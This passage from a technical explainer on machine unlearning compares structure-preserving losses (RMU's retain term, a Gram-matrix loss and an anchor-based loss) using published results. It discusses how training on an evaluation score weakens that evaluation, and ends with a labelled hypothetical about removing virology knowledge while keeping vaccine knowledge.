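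Holding hidden states in place is much stricter than preserving the distances between them. For 500 inputs with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, it fixes 2,048,000 numbers, while preserving every distance fixes only 124,750. Preserving only distances lets all the hidden states shift or rotate together, which could make it easier for an edit to remove the targeted knowledge. But RMU's later layers still depend on the old coordinates, so holding positions suits RMU better. A loss on distances makes more sense when the later layers are also training, and it needs a second loss on the model's answers so that those layers learn to use the new arrangement.

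### The Gram-matrix loss

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Preserve and Sculpt*, used a loss on pairwise structure to fine-tune CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. For each batch of $N$ pictures, the calculation has three steps:

1. Run the pictures through the original and the current model, and scale every feature vector to length 1.
2. Within each model, take the inner product of every pair of vectors. The resulting table is a Gram matrix, $S$ for the original model and $S'$ for the current one.
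3. Average the absolute differences between matching entries:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}}=\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\big|S_{ij}-S'_{ij}\big|.$$

They add a similar term for the patches within each picture. The cosine distance between two pictures is $1-S_{ij}$, so the loss is also the average change in cosine distance. The loss cannot be smaller than the Gromov-Wasserstein distance computed with absolute differences, because it pairs each picture with itself instead of searching for the best matching.

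With one labelled image per class, average accuracy over 11 datasets was 73.6% with the Gram-matrix loss, 72.8% with the best loss that penalized changes to individual features or outputs, and 72.4% with neither. With 16 images per class, the accuracies were 86.9%, 86.2% and 86.2%. These small gains are on the new tasks, so they don't measure how much old knowledge the model kept.

### Stake the Points

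Hong, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Stake the Points*, designed a loss for unlearning itself. It compares retained examples with fixed reference points, called anchors, instead of with one another:

1. A language model describes the visible features of each class, such as an airplane's wings and tail fin. A frozen encoder turns each description into a vector $a_j$, which is the anchor for that class.
2. Before unlearning, record the similarity of every retained example's feature vector $v_i$ to every anchor, $S_{ij}=\langle v_i,a_j\rangle$.
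3. During unlearning, pass the new feature vectors through a small trainable network, the projector, and compute the same similarities again.
4. Reward agreement between the old and new similarities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=-\frac1b\sum_{j=1}^{b}\cos\big(S_j^{\text{ori}},S_j^{\text{unl}}\big),$$

where $b$ is the number of anchors and $S_j$ lists anchor $j$'s similarities to all the examples. A second term penalises changes to the weights that affect this loss most.

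Hong and colleagues made classifiers misclassify 256 chosen training pictures, then removed one component of their method at a time. All versions forgot every chosen picture, but they differed in accuracy on the retained ones:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Full method | 61.7% | 83.3% |
| Without the alignment loss | 42.4% | 80.5% |
| Without the penalty on weight changes | 60.7% | 82.3% |
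| Without extra regularisation of the classifier | 59.8% | 83.0% |

The alignment loss was the most important component on both datasets, but it helped far more on CIFAR-10, where even the full method lost 38 points. The conditions were harsh because Hong and colleagues assumed that the developer no longer had the retain set. They replaced it with forget images altered until their features resembled those of other classes. Using squared error instead of cosine in the alignment loss cut retained accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 49.7%.

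They tested only image models, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and no published study seems to have tried this loss or the Gram-matrix loss for unlearning in a language model. The three losses leave different kinds of movement unpenalised:

| Loss | What it preserves | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| RMU's retain term | The position of each hidden state | No movement of retain inputs at the chosen layer |
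| Anchor loss | The pattern of similarities to fixed anchors | Movement that leaves those similarities alone, or that the projector can undo |
| Gram-matrix loss | The angle between every pair of inputs | Rotating or reflecting all inputs together, and changes in vector length |

### When training uses the test score

Once a developer trains a model to preserve the distances between its hidden states, a good distance score is weaker evidence that the model kept its knowledge. Training may preserve the distances between the training examples without preserving anything else. Chen and colleagues, for example, used RSA to check that their loss had preserved CLIP's structure, but RSA measures nearly the same thing as the loss.

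Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, tested whether training for similarity carries over to held-out data. Their subject was recordings of electrical brain activity, not language models. Nineteen people imagined movements of their hands, feet or tongue, and a network learned to tell the movements apart. Notaro and colleagues added $\lambda(1-\text{CKA})$ to the loss to make different people's recordings more alike in structure, then measured the agreement with RSA on held-out data:

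| Weight $\lambda$ | Highest CKA in training | Mean RSA on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.153 |
| 1 | 0.541 | 0.170 |
| 10 | 0.545 | 0.118 |
| 30 | 0.544 | 0.135 |

Increasing the objective's weight from 1 to 30 didn't raise held-out agreement. At the heaviest weight, mean RSA was 0.135, compared with 0.153 without the objective. There were only three random seeds, with large differences between them, so this gap isn't evidence that the objective lowered agreement. CKA in training also barely changed as the weight increased.

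A simulation in the same paper shows how a score can rise too far. Notaro and colleagues created twelve artificial subjects whose true agreement was 0.30. A flexible adjustment that gave every subject's data the same variances and correlations raised the measured agreement from 0.46 to 0.84, although the underlying arrangements had not changed.

The final test should use different inputs and a different score from those used in training. After training with a Gram-matrix loss, neighbour overlap on unseen questions is a better test than RSA on the retain set, and accuracy on those questions is better still. The unseen questions should cover different facts, since paraphrases of training examples would be too easy. The control edits need the same added loss, or the comparison will unfairly favour the real edit.

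Repeated attempts can also let a damaged model pass, even without a special loss. If a damaged model has a 10% chance of passing, and the developer tries seven independent edits that all do the same damage, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.9^7$, or 52%. The developer should keep one set of questions unused until the choice of edit is final.

### A hypothetical case

In this invented example, a developer uses RMU to remove dangerous virology knowledge from a model. RSA in the near band is 0.910, below its limit of 0.957. Of the 20 vaccine prompts in the band, 17 score lower than they do under any of the five control edits, compared with about three expected by chance. The other 80 prompts show no such excess. The scores first fall at the lowest layer that RMU edited and stay low in the layers above it.

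The developer writes 200 new vaccine questions, confirms the damage, and tries two remedies:

| Model | Vaccine questions | Dangerous virology questions | Near-band RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 82% | 64% | 1.000 |
| First edit | 64% | 29% | 0.910 |
| Gentler edit | 75% | 45% | 0.948 |
| First edit with vaccine texts in the retain set | 80% | 31% | 0.961 |

The gentler edit leaves too much dangerous knowledge and still harms the answers about vaccines, so the developer rejects it. The broader retain set fixes most of the damage, and the model still forgets almost as much dangerous knowledge. Since the damage was confined to one subject, the developer doesn't need a structure-preserving loss.

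The developer then opens the reserved questions, which cover other facts about vaccines. The base model answers 81% correctly and the new version 79%, and neighbour overlap is within the range of the controls. The developer accepts the new version, noting that 200 questions are too few to rule out a loss of a few points.
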